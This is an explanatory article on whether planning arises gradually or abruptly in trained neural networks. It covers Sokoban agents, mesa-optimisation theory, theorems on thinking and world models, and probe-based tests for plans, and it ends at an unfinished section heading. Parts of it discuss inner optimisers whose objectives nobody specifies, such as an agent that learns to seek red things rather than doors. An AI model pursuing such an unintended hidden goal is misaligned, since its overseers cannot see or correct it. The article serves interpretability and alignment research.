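# How planning begins in trained neural networks: gradual growth or a threshold, and whether planning takes over

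## What is a planning loop, and what is in dispute?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by first working out what would follow from it. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote planners by hand. A chess program, for example, contained code that generated moves, examined the resulting positions and picked the best line. Since 2019, researchers have gathered evidence that some neural networks do something similar, although nobody built a planner into them. They trained these networks only to earn a high score, but the networks seem to have developed an ability to try out possible futures internally. Nobody yet understands well how that happens. The ability may grow gradually out of simpler habits, or it may appear over a short and identifiable stretch of training. Once it has formed, it may remain a minor aid or come to control most of what the network does.

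### What training does to a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns numbers describing a situation into numbers representing an action or a word. It has anywhere from thousands to many billions of adjustable parameters, called weights. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. The weights usually start out random and are then adjusted by a training algorithm, so no engineer decides what any single weight does. The algorithm runs the network, measures how good its outputs were, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have improved the result, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

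In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent acts repeatedly in an environment and after each action receives a reward, a number that measures its success. The agent is trained to increase its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Much of the evidence on learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a Sokoban agent with a reward of −0.01 for every step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the puzzle. They multiplied future rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay, so a +10 fifty steps ahead counts for only about 2.2.

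Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, whose agent design most later Sokoban studies adopted, give the basic weight update in this form:

(g − v(h)) · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here h is what the agent has observed so far, a is the action it took, π(a | h) is the probability the network assigned to that action, g is the return that followed, and v(h) is the return the network predicted. The ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make action a more probable. The update makes the action more likely in such situations if the return was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. The expression contains no term for a plan or for a model of the environment. If planning arises under this rule, it is because weights that happen to support it lead to higher returns.

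Researchers study this process by saving copies of the network, called checkpoints, as it trains. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million transitions (single steps of play) and examined a checkpoint every million transitions over the first 50 million. They report a batch size of 16 stretches of 20 steps. If each update used one batch, there are roughly 3,000 updates between neighbouring checkpoints, and a change that began and ended within that interval would look instantaneous.

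The agent of Guez and colleagues is model-free, meaning that its builders supplied neither a model of the environment nor a procedure for looking ahead. Other agents have a planner built in. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with the exact rules of the game and a handwritten tree search. Its successor, MuZero, learns its own model of the game but still uses a handwritten search. "Model-free" describes what the builders supplied, and an agent may still learn a model or a way of looking ahead during training. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found weights in a model-free Sokoban agent that encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game.

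### The loop and its vocabulary

A planning loop is a repeated internal process with these steps:

1. Propose a course of action.
2. Predict its results with a world model.
3. Judge the predicted results against some goal.
4. Revise the proposal if the results look poor, and go back to step 2.
5. Act, once a proposal is good enough or time runs out.

Everything before step 5 happens inside the network, while the environment either stays the same or changes independently. Bush and colleagues set similar conditions for saying that an agent plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They restrict the word to planning at the moment of decision, which excludes what reinforcement learning researchers call "background planning", in which an agent uses a world model during training to improve its habits.

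A world model is an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's own actions. When it predicts the outcome of an action that the agent has not taken and may never take, the prediction is a counterfactual. (Koen Holtman's "counterfactual planning", from 2021, is a method for designing safety mechanisms, in which builders have an agent plan in a deliberately altered model of the world, and is a different thing.)

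A plan is a sequence of future actions that the network represents before the agent takes them. Search also requires the network to generate several candidate plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) separated the two because Guez and colleagues had claimed that their agent planned but had not said precisely what this meant. The 2024 study found a plan in the agent's activations but no sign that the agent had compared several plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. An agent that repeatedly revises a single plan still runs a planning loop, even if it never compares alternatives.

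A heuristic is a learned rule that maps a situation to an action without predicting the action's later results. A very good heuristic can be hard to distinguish from planning. Guez and colleagues consider a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They measure planning by its effects rather than by the network's internal workings, testing whether the agent copes with new layouts, learns from little data, and does better when it has more time to compute. If planning is defined by mechanism, the imitator does not plan, because its heuristic immediately gives the answer that repeated planning would have reached. Researchers call this replacement of planning with a heuristic amortisation.

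The last term comes from the AI safety literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms are optimisers because they search through possible weights. A trained network that itself searches for high-scoring plans would also be one. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is inner optimiser. A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in very well because its designer optimised it, but does no optimising itself. The paper also warns against picturing the inner optimiser as a small agent inside the network, since the term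 refers to the network itself when it runs this kind of algorithm.

They care because nobody specifies the inner objective. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour will look the same either way until it encounters a blue door.

### A door that locks behind the agent

An invented example shows how these parts differ in action. The grid is a corridor of seven squares, numbered from left to right, and the agent starts on square 3. A chest on square 7 opens only if the agent arrives with a key, which lies on square 1. A door between squares 4 and 5 locks permanently once the agent goes through it. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, and opening the chest adds 10. The attempt ends after 20 steps.

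Suppose the key lay on the way to the chest in most training grids. Training could then easily have produced the heuristic "move towards the chest". In this corridor, an agent following that heuristic goes through the door and up to the chest without a key, cannot go back, and scores −2.0.

Now the agent gets a general model of such grids. The model represents that these doors lock, that chests need keys, and where keys tend to lie, but not the layout of the agent's current corridor. The agent can use the model to simulate typical corridors and find a better rule, which is to fetch the nearest key and then go to the chest. In this corridor, following the rule takes two steps left and six right, and scores 9.2. The agent still applies the rule without predicting where it will lead in this corridor.

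A planning agent needs a situational world model, which is a model of its current surroundings. For example, the agent proposes walking right. The model predicts that the agent will end up at the chest without a key, trapped behind a locked door, and the agent scores that outcome at −2.0. It revises the proposal to go left first, scores the new predicted outcome at 9.2, and sets off, having considered the walk into the trap only as a counterfactual.

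So far the planner and the agent with the better rule have made the same eight moves. We can tell them apart by adding a second self-locking door between squares 1 and 2 and a second key on square 6. An agent that fetches the nearest key now gets shut in on square 1. An agent that walks straight to the chest picks up the other key on the way and scores 9.6.

| What guides the agent | First corridor | Second corridor |
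|---|---|---|
| Heuristic: move towards the chest | −2.0 | 9.6 |
| Rule rehearsed on a general model: nearest key first | 9.2 | −2.0 |
| Planning loop on a model of this corridor | 9.2 | 9.6 |

In the second corridor the crude heuristic and the planner move identically and earn the same return, so someone who watched only that corridor could not tell them apart, and training on the return would not favour either. A longer list of heuristics would also handle both corridors. Planning becomes useful when layouts vary too much for a list of practical length to cover them, and Guez and colleagues chose their test environments with this in mind. One of these environments, Boxworld, closely resembles the corridor. The agent opens coloured boxes with matching keys, each key works once, and opening the wrong box can leave the agent permanently stuck.

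### Ruthenis's claims, and four questions that they raise

Thane Ruthenis framed the current question about the origin of planning in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much discussion of AI safety takes place. He claimed that planning grows step by step out of heuristics, that it then gradually takes over the network by overriding or rewriting the heuristics around it, and that there may be no discrete point at which this becomes noticeable. He labelled the post highly speculative, expected much of it to be wrong, and said no one had ever observed the central process it described, but he considered the takeover one of the more plausible parts.

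His picture has two components in one network, heuristics and a planner, which often disagree about what to do. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, doubts that networks will contain a separate planner. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who does not search but uses heuristics shaped by years of searching with more time. On this view, networks contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities mixed in. The stack improves gradually from one generation of models to the next, and no cut-off separates networks that optimise internally from those that do not. The main reason given is that a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers would need a new layer for each repetition of a search step, and the post expects condensed heuristics to make better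 use of the space.

The post concedes that this argument is weaker for networks that reuse the same layers, as the Sokoban agents do. A clean planning loop in one of those agents would therefore be only weak evidence against the post's view of language models, most of which pass each input through a fixed stack of layers.

Both accounts expect gradual growth, but "planning begins gradually" can mean several things, because four questions hide in it.

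The mechanism exists from the first checkpoint at which the weights can carry out the steps of the loop, whether or not anything depends on those steps. Researchers look for traces of it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information, such as the next push of a box, from the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

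To find out when a plan affects the agent's actions, researchers have to change the network's activations so that they represent a different plan, then check whether the agent follows it.

Planning can begin before it shows in behaviour, because a plan that leads to the same actions as the agent's heuristics does not change what the agent does, as in the second corridor. An agent can also appear to plan when it is only following heuristics. Bush and colleagues undertook their study partly because the planning-like behaviour of earlier Sokoban agents might have come from complicated heuristics. The usual behavioural test gives the agent thinking steps, which are extra steps of computation before it may act. The resulting rise in its success rate is called the planning effect.

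Whether planning dominates depends on its share in the network's decisions. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the internal channels of a trained Sokoban agent into 59 that hold its planned paths and 37 that do not, then erased what each group carried over from one step to the next. Erasing the path channels cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing the others cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%. So this agent relies heavily on its stored plan when training is over. Takeover means that planning's share in decisions rises during training until planning overrides or rewrites the heuristics. Testing for it would require repeating the measurement at many checkpoints.

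The answers may differ on when planning begins and on whether it begins gradually or abruptly. The onset of planning is the stretch of training over which planning goes from absent to established. It is abrupt if that stretch is short compared with the whole of training, and gradual otherwise. A mechanism might form slowly, with little visible benefit, and then change the network's behaviour within a few updates once its last part works. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* leaves room for such a case because it predicts gradual growth inside the network but allows for sharp jumps in its behaviour.

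## How could a network of learned reflexes come to plan?

Ruthenis explains the origin of planning with a story about a network that learns to play platform games, in which a character runs, jumps and avoids traps. The network starts as a bundle of heuristics, such as jumping when a projectile approaches and walking right when the exit is on the right. Ruthenis then makes the game harder in stages. At each stage the old heuristics no longer bring enough reward, and weights that support something more flexible begin to bring more. The planning loop is the last of the story's six milestones.

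### The six milestones

Suppose first that jump height varies from level to level. A network with some memory can make a test jump at the start of each level and adjust its movement heuristics to the result. Adjusting heuristics in known ways is the first milestone. Jump height is a single number, so training can build in a fixed procedure for using it. In 2022, Ruthenis thought language models such as GPT-3 could already make this kind of adjustment easily.

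The second milestone comes when rules start to combine. Some levels contain vases that the player must not break, enemies to shoot, and ceilings with spikes, and the jump button also fires a shot. Jumping near a vase can therefore break it, and shooting an enemy from under the spikes can send the player into them. Ruthenis supposes that there are too many such combinations for the network to memorise an adjustment for each. It then has to find adjustments that training never supplied, by trying things during play and keeping what works. To recognise what works, it needs an internal standard of success. He therefore counts it as an inner optimiser from this point on, although it only experiments and does not yet plan.

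Live trials can break a vase or kill the character, which pushes the network toward the third milestone, adjusting its heuristics by internal deliberation. To do this, it needs a rudimentary world model that covers spikes, vases and how shots affect them. It imagines playing a typical level and revises its heuristics when the imagined attempt goes badly. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it has to keep the revision in memory.

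Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because simple objects combine into poisoned spikes or an enemy hiding in a vase, and those combine again into a boss covered in poisoned spikes. The fourth milestone, abstraction, is the ability to treat such a compound as one thing, keeping only the properties that matter from outside. The fifth is a set of basic concepts from which the network can assemble a description of any object. Ruthenis compares these concepts to NAND gates, a single type of logic gate from which engineers can build any digital circuit. Endless novelty pushes the network to develop them, and they make it more general.

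The planning loop develops under a different pressure, in environments where a small change in the actions leads to a very different outcome and success takes a precise sequence that fits the current level. The network finds that sequence by running the loop on a model of the level. Ruthenis doesn't think this requires anything beyond heuristics. He describes planning as heuristics about heuristics, such as how to assemble a model or propose a sequence of moves, so he expects it to grow gradually.

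The order of the milestones seems less certain than the pressures that lead to them. Sokoban contains only walls, boxes, targets and the player, so a network could run a planning loop there without abstraction over compounds or a complete set of basic concepts. The fourth and fifth milestones matter for planning in an open-ended world, but they can't be prerequisites for all planning.

### From typical levels to this level

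For Ruthenis, planning becomes possible when a general world model turns into a situational one. A general model yields only heuristics that have to serve every level, and the corridors with self-locking doors make it possible to put a number on this limit. Suppose that 80% of grids resemble the first corridor and 20% the second. Fetching the nearest key first then earns 6.96 on average, and walking straight to the chest earns 0.32. An agent that models the corridor it is actually in earns 9.28. In general,

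max over π of Σ p(m) · V(π, m) ≤ Σ p(m) · max over π of V(π, m)

where m is a possible layout, p(m) is how often it occurs, and V(π, m) is what behaviour π earns there. The left side is the best single behaviour for all layouts, and the right side is the best behaviour for each. The gap, 2.32 in this example, is the most that knowledge of the present layout can add.

A longer list of heuristics would also close that gap, unless layouts vary too much for a list to cover them. Ruthenis therefore attributes the pressure to develop a situational model to chaotic and highly varied environments.

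Ruthenis's sequence from general to situational also seems to assume that the agent has to work out its surroundings bit by bit. In Sokoban, the input shows the whole board at every step. A network that has learned how pushes work can apply that knowledge directly to the board it sees, and the two together already amount to a situational model. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the network designs behind earlier work on planning in model-free agents suit only tasks with a complete view from above. That work may therefore have skipped the step Ruthenis regards as decisive.

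A situational model is easier to see forming in agents that have to keep track of where they are. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes foraging agents with a recurrent memory, which passes some of the network's activations from one time step to the next. Probes could read the agent's position relative to a fixed origin from this memory, and they became more accurate as training went on. That looks like one part of a situational model forming gradually. But a record of positions doesn't predict what any action would do, so it falls well short of a planning loop.

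### Does variety require generality, and generality an optimiser?

Ruthenis uses two premises to extend the argument beyond platform games. The first is that a network can perform efficiently in a sufficiently varied world only if it is general, meaning it can learn the rules of any new domain. Nobody could predict an animal's behaviour by computing the motion of each of its particles, so an efficient model treats the animal as a single object with its own rules. New objects of this kind keep appearing, from weather systems to newly defined mathematical functions, and their rules have little in common. Ruthenis concludes that no fixed set of special-purpose rules is enough.

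But the weight updates depend only on situations that occur in training. Even if the real world has endlessly many situations, the training set is finite, and a network that handles only the situations in that set scores as well on them as a network that generalizes.

Combinations of features are also less of a problem for heuristics than Ruthenis suggests. If a level can contain any combination of 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible levels. If each feature requires its own adjustment whatever else is present, 20 heuristics cover them all. If pairs of features interact as well, another 190 are enough. The number of heuristics becomes unmanageable only when the right response depends on many features jointly. In Ruthenis's own example, "the jump button fires" interacts with "there is a vase nearby" and with "there are spikes overhead", which makes only two pairs. Sokoban supports his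 argument better, because whether a push is safe can depend on where all the other boxes are.

The second premise is that generality requires an inner optimiser. The argument is that training finds heuristics that work in the old domains, but the network must find its own in a new one. Finding them is optimisation, which needs a criterion, so the network must contain a search process and a goal.

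This inference confuses having suitable heuristics with having searched for them. At the first milestone, the network arrives at suitable heuristics for a new level without searching, because it measures the jump height and applies a fixed procedure. A larger network could learn a much more complex mapping from early observations of a level to good heuristics for it. This would amortise the search for heuristics, rather than the search for actions, by replacing it with a learned rule. The network would fail on sufficiently strange levels, but a real optimiser with limited time also fails on some levels. Ruthenis's argument is about a system that copes with *any* environment, and no actual network does. The argument still supports the weaker claim that a network has to store more to do without search as the range of domains widens.

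### When search pays

Hubinger and colleagues treat the matter as a question of cost from the beginning. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. (A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions.) Training can spend its bits in two ways. It can tune heuristics directly, or it can build a search procedure that will supply further bits each time the network runs. Suppose the environment comes in N versions, each of which requires a completely different policy. Let P be the number of bits that training supplies, x the number that the network's own search supplies in each version, and f(x) what training must spend to build such a search. Each version then receives

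(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network must divide its tuning among all N versions, but its search works in full on whichever version it faces. As N grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes relatively more useful. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so the network gains from adding search until one more bit of it requires N bits of training.

The paper doesn't specify f, but whether search comes in gradually depends on the function's shape. Suppose P = 1,000, and compare two invented versions of f. In the first, f(x) = 10x², so the number of bits search needs rises smoothly from zero. In the second, any search at all needs 200 bits to set up and 10 more for each bit it delivers, and it can deliver at most 20 bits.

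| Versions of the environment (N) | Best x with smooth cost | Best x with set-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 |

If the resources needed for search grow smoothly with the amount of search, a little more variety always justifies a little more search. But if search also needs a fixed amount of resources to set up, it isn't worthwhile below 20 versions, and full search is worthwhile above 20. So diversity alone doesn't determine whether planning begins gradually, though experimenters have since measured thresholds in task diversity for other learned abilities.

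The formula also compares finished networks, but training has to get to them by small steps. There must be a path of weight changes along which performance improves more or less continuously, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. They suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any gain, in which case training could miss a planner that would have done very well. Ruthenis in effect proposes such a path, in which every milestone improves performance before the next one begins. If he is right, only a small part of the search algorithm has to be in place before it starts to help.

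Diverse tasks favour search, but a penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance, because search takes time while the network runs. Developers used far more computation to train many of the models of 2019 than to run them, and the paper predicted that those models would consist mostly of tuned heuristics. Chess, Go and shogi seemed to be exceptions, because the best programs for them used handwritten search. Recurrent networks are less limited by the computation available at each step, because they can store intermediate results and continue from them at the next.

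Pressure for compact solutions can also favour search, even without any diversity in training. For example, a network might have to output the route through one very long maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a general procedure for finding routes is short. If training strongly favours short solutions, it may produce a network that can solve all mazes even though it was trained on only one. Ruthenis's sequence gives no reason to expect this, because in his account variety alone drives the development of planning. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a few simple rules already give perfect play, so search would not improve it.

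Hubinger and colleagues mention that a network might also come to plan by learning to predict people. People often plan, so predicting them may require machinery for reasoning about plans, which the network could then reuse to make plans of its own.

### Schmied's alternative

Elias Schmied gives other people a much larger role. In an essay drafted in January 2023 and published three years later, he argues against the common idea that reflexes generalise into heuristics and heuristics into a general planner. He doesn't believe this happened in humans. He thinks what we call long-term planning is a collection of separate, rather superficial habits that people pick up from one another.

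Schmied takes one example from Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety. Byrnes described someone who wants a particular cake and orders it well in advance, and he saw this as the brain planning with its world model. Schmied thinks the model involved is much smaller. In his account, the person vividly imagines eating the cake and has learned from others the story that food arrives if you order it. He doubts that trial and error could teach this connection, because the reward comes a week after the action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem, and Schmied suspects that the brain never solves it over such spans. He also says that school leavers who start comparing universities do so mostly because it is normal at that age.

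He argues that people nevertheless look so goal-directed because of cultural selection. People whose habits happened to serve long-term goals became successful and gained status, so others copied them. Over thousands of years, this filled the culture with habits that look like planning. A start-up founder, for example, adopts an existing role that includes talking and thinking in terms of goals.

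Schmied's evidence is mostly introspection, and he says he barely knows the relevant fields. One reader replied that a person alone with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would still get better at the game, so some of this learning must work without other people. Schmied also limits his claim to long-term planning and grants that people have very general heuristics for their immediate surroundings. His account is therefore compatible with a planning loop in a Sokoban agent that looks a few dozen moves ahead.

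It matters more for networks that learn from human writing. These could learn to plan the way they learn other habits in the text, one pattern at a time. There would then be no single planner whose start anyone could date. Schmied also concludes, reassuringly, that planning learned as explicit behaviour is less likely to have a hidden goal of its own.

### Theorems on thinking and world models

Since 2025, several papers have replaced parts of these informal accounts with proofs. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked why training on reward would favour thinking, given that a thought brings no reward itself and changes nothing outside the agent. They add "thought states" to the usual description of an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent either acts or takes a thought action that changes only its thought state.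 Each step spent thinking delays the reward and so multiplies its value by the discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

The paper's first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If the agent would eventually settle on some action after k thoughts, it could get more reward by taking that action at once, because the delay discounts the reward by γᵏ. Thinking can still be useful during training, before the policy is optimal. An improvement step selects a thought only if the value of continuing from the new thought state, multiplied by γ, exceeds the value of every action available now. For this to happen, the agent must already contain a better way of behaving that the thought can switch on.

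One example is a corridor of ten squares, with two thought states and γ = 0.9. At first, the agent walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first state switches to the second and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it skips this thought when it is close to the goal. After ten it always walks to the goal without thinking, so the thought has been amortised.

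In a second experiment, on a 5-by-5 grid, Hanna and Corrado first trained a network to imitate an agent that went to one of two corners depending on a signal, and then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The network learned much faster if it could give itself the signals. Networks without the imitation training never learned the task, even when they could give themselves signals.

This supports Ruthenis on one point, that useful heuristics have to come before the thinking that draws on them. But thinking in this model involves no prediction or search, and each thought takes a time step. A planning loop that runs inside the network between two actions adds no such delay, so the proof that optimal policies don't think is no reason to expect the loop to disappear.

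Ghugare and colleagues object to the emphasis on earlier training. They study policies with limited computation per decision and bounded program length, which rules out storing an answer for every situation. Using standard results from complexity theory, they prove that for some tasks a policy with more computation does arbitrarily better than any policy with less, and that on some tasks the best low-computation policy matches the optimal one throughout training but then fails on infinitely many longer problems. The two papers are compatible because Hanna and Corrado's optimal policy can look up the right action instantly, while Ghugare and colleagues study policies that can't.

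In the experiments, some networks applied the same block several times before each action. One task was Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. On a 4-by-5 board, a network with ten repetitions solved 72.3% of the training problems, compared with 1.6% for a standard network of similar size and 0.3% for a deep network without repetition. The deep network used about twice the computation and five times the parameters, so the amount of computation can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the same operation seems to matter as well, and a planning loop needs repetition. But the paper reports no search for plans inside these networks, and the theorems show only that helpful computation exists, not that training finds it.

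World models have a theorem of their own. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to recover the rules of the environment just by watching its choices. To find the probability P that an action leads to a certain result, offer the agent two goals: that the result follows at most k times in the next m attempts, or that it follows more than k times. The agent must commit itself with its first move, and a competent agent picks the likelier goal. As k rises, its choice flips close to k = mP, which reveals P. The error is at most

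√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.024 at n = 1,001. The paper proves that no such bound is possible for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. A set of reflexes can achieve such goals perfectly without a world model, but an agent needs one for goals with several steps.

This supports part of Ruthenis's first premise, since broad competence at long tasks requires knowledge of how the world works, but it gives much less support to the second. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table with the right move for every goal would pass their test. The term "world model" is also used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing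 one. The theorem assumes a fixed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A corridor with self-locking doors breaks that assumption, and so does Sokoban, where a box in a corner stays there. The theorem also doesn't cover building a model of unfamiliar surroundings, which is the step Ruthenis cares about most.

Richens and colleagues draw a conclusion that conflicts with Schmied's account. The goals in their proof are simple choices between navigation tasks for a solitary agent. An animal that had to get these right at the first attempt would need a world model even without social pressure, whereas some theories hold that social life drove the evolution of abilities such as imagining alternatives. The animal would still have to learn to plan with its model, and Schmied attributes that learning to culture.

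*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully observe, provided that δ is below one half. The proof also shows that the test requires little planning. Because it has unlimited time, an agent in a partly hidden world can pursue the test goals optimally by calculating which goal is likelier, choosing its first move correctly, and then wandering at random. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might not hold if agents also had to be quick.

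## How can one tell that a network plans?

Neither good play nor a world model proves that an agent plans, so researchers who claim to have found planning have had to state what evidence would show it. Their standards differ, and a network can meet one but not another.

### Three published standards

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them and let them influence its actions, which is close to how other fields define planning. Classical AI treats planning as a search for actions that reach a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Reinforcement learning researchers usually add that the agent must consult an explicit world model, which would exclude model-free agents by definition. Bush and colleagues drop that condition and require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Evaluation is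 hard to show, and their direct evidence for it is mostly a set of examples in which a route appears in the agent's activations and disappears once it proves infeasible, or the agent plans to move two boxes to the same target and then chooses a new target for one of them.

The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues asks for less and states it more exactly. Let z_t be the network's activations now, s_k a possible future state, and a_k the action the agent takes there. The network causally represents a plan if some simple model m satisfies

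a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average, for k > t

and if this still holds after researchers alter z_t, so that the agent now does what m reads from the altered activations. Because m also receives the future state, the network doesn't have to store its plan as a list of moves. It is enough if m can read that a box on a certain square will go right. The network need not have predicted or judged anything, which the study demands only for search.

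*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a standard for planning in language models, which produce text one token (roughly a word) at a time. It calls planning latent if the model doesn't write the plan out. The model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes it both to produce that word later, with at least one token in between (forward planning), and to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). For example, a model plans backward if it continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant". In the corridor with the locking door, the equivalent would be a representation of opening the chest that also causes the agent to fetch the key.

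Amortisation shows how much these standards differ. A network could learn to write the right route into its memory as soon as it is shown a corridor, without trying out alternatives. Such a network would causally represent a plan, and it could also satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions if changing the represented goal also changed the steps leading to it. But it would fail Bush and colleagues' standard because it evaluates nothing. A network that simulated many futures could pass that standard and fail the others if no simple model could read the plan from its internal format.

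### Reading activations with a probe

In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer holds 32 activations for every square of the board. Their probe sorts squares into five classes, according to whether the next box to leave the square will go up, down, left or right, or whether no box will ever leave it. For each class k it computes

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 activations at the square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The dot means that the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The class with the largest total is the probe's reading. To train it, the researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels, recorded where the boxes went, and adjusted the weights until the readings matched.

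The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. As a further check, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board to see how much they could predict without the network.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If boxes leave only 4 of 64 squares, a probe that always predicts "never" is right 94% of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each class, it combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases the probe detects, then it averages the classes with equal weight. A probe that always predicts "never" would score about 0.19 out of 1.

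A failed probe rules out only one guess about the format of the plan. Bush and colleagues also tested whether their agent stores a timetable, with an entry for each upcoming action up to ten steps ahead. Probes with access to a whole layer did only somewhat better than probes on the raw board. The agent's plan was organised by square, so anyone who had looked only for a timetable might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

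### Why a readable future is not yet a plan

Hanna and Ameisen consider a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 6, a probe could probably predict that 12 will come three places later. But the model needs no plan to continue the sequence, only the last number and the rule "add two". The probe has just learned which later number goes with a 6. A model that always produces the same token is even easier to predict, and it needs no plan either.

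The same problem affects any agent that follows a fixed rule in a predictable environment. The present state determines what happens next, so a full description of the present is enough, in principle, to predict the agent's future moves. Small probes and comparisons with the raw input reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a network represents "key on the left, chest on the right", the agent's next moves may be easier to predict from that representation than from the raw picture, even if the network has no plan.

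Hanna and Ameisen tested this on a result that an earlier study by Dong and colleagues had treated as evidence of planning. They gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Before the models wrote anything, they used a probe to predict which of the four most common animals each model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. The researchers then replaced all activations at the last token of the prompt with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. Every model they tried switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. This shows that the probe's success was not evidence that the model relied on the information the probe detected. The models may still have chosen an animal in advance, because the information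 could also be at earlier tokens, which the swap left unchanged.

A model may not be planning even if its representation of a later word affects whether it writes that word. While reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so the representation probably fails the backward condition even though it meets the forward one.

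### Changing the activations

The weights of a probe also tell researchers how to intervene. To make a square represent class k, Bush and colleagues add the weights for that class to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises l_k by w_k · w_k, the sum of the squared weights, which is always positive. The probe's output therefore always shifts towards k, so only the agent's behaviour is informative. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Any large disturbance might change what an agent does, so they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. These interventions succeeded far less often.

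Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the reading to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights, and ‖p‖² the sum of their squares. If h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 10, the reading starts at 3, and the formula changes h to (1.84, 1.12), which gives a reading of 10. Adding p itself to h would give (4, 4) and a reading of 28. If α is too low, the change does not affect the agent's behavior, and if it is too high, the agent starts to act at random.

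Making a network fail is weaker evidence of planning than steering its output, because a network can fail for many reasons. Hanna and Ameisen work with "features", patterns of activation that each ideally stand for one concept. They set the features for a planned word to zero where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When they did the same to randomly chosen features, zeroing occasionally hurt the model, but boosting never helped it. The pattern for "accountant" might also happen to resemble the pattern that produces "an". To test for this, they froze all other features and boosted those for the planned word again. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate steps.

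A failed intervention is harder to interpret. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe for the agent's own moves predicted them fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3%, but pushing activations along it changed the next action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. Counting any harmless change of direction as a success raised the figure to only 20.7%. At least part of this failure came from the method of intervention, and not from the agent hardly using the information, because in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in 53.2% of cases by directly editing the internal channels for the agent's movement. They think these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they had not restricted the test to such moments.

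### A ladder of tests

The available tests can be put in order from weak to strong evidence.

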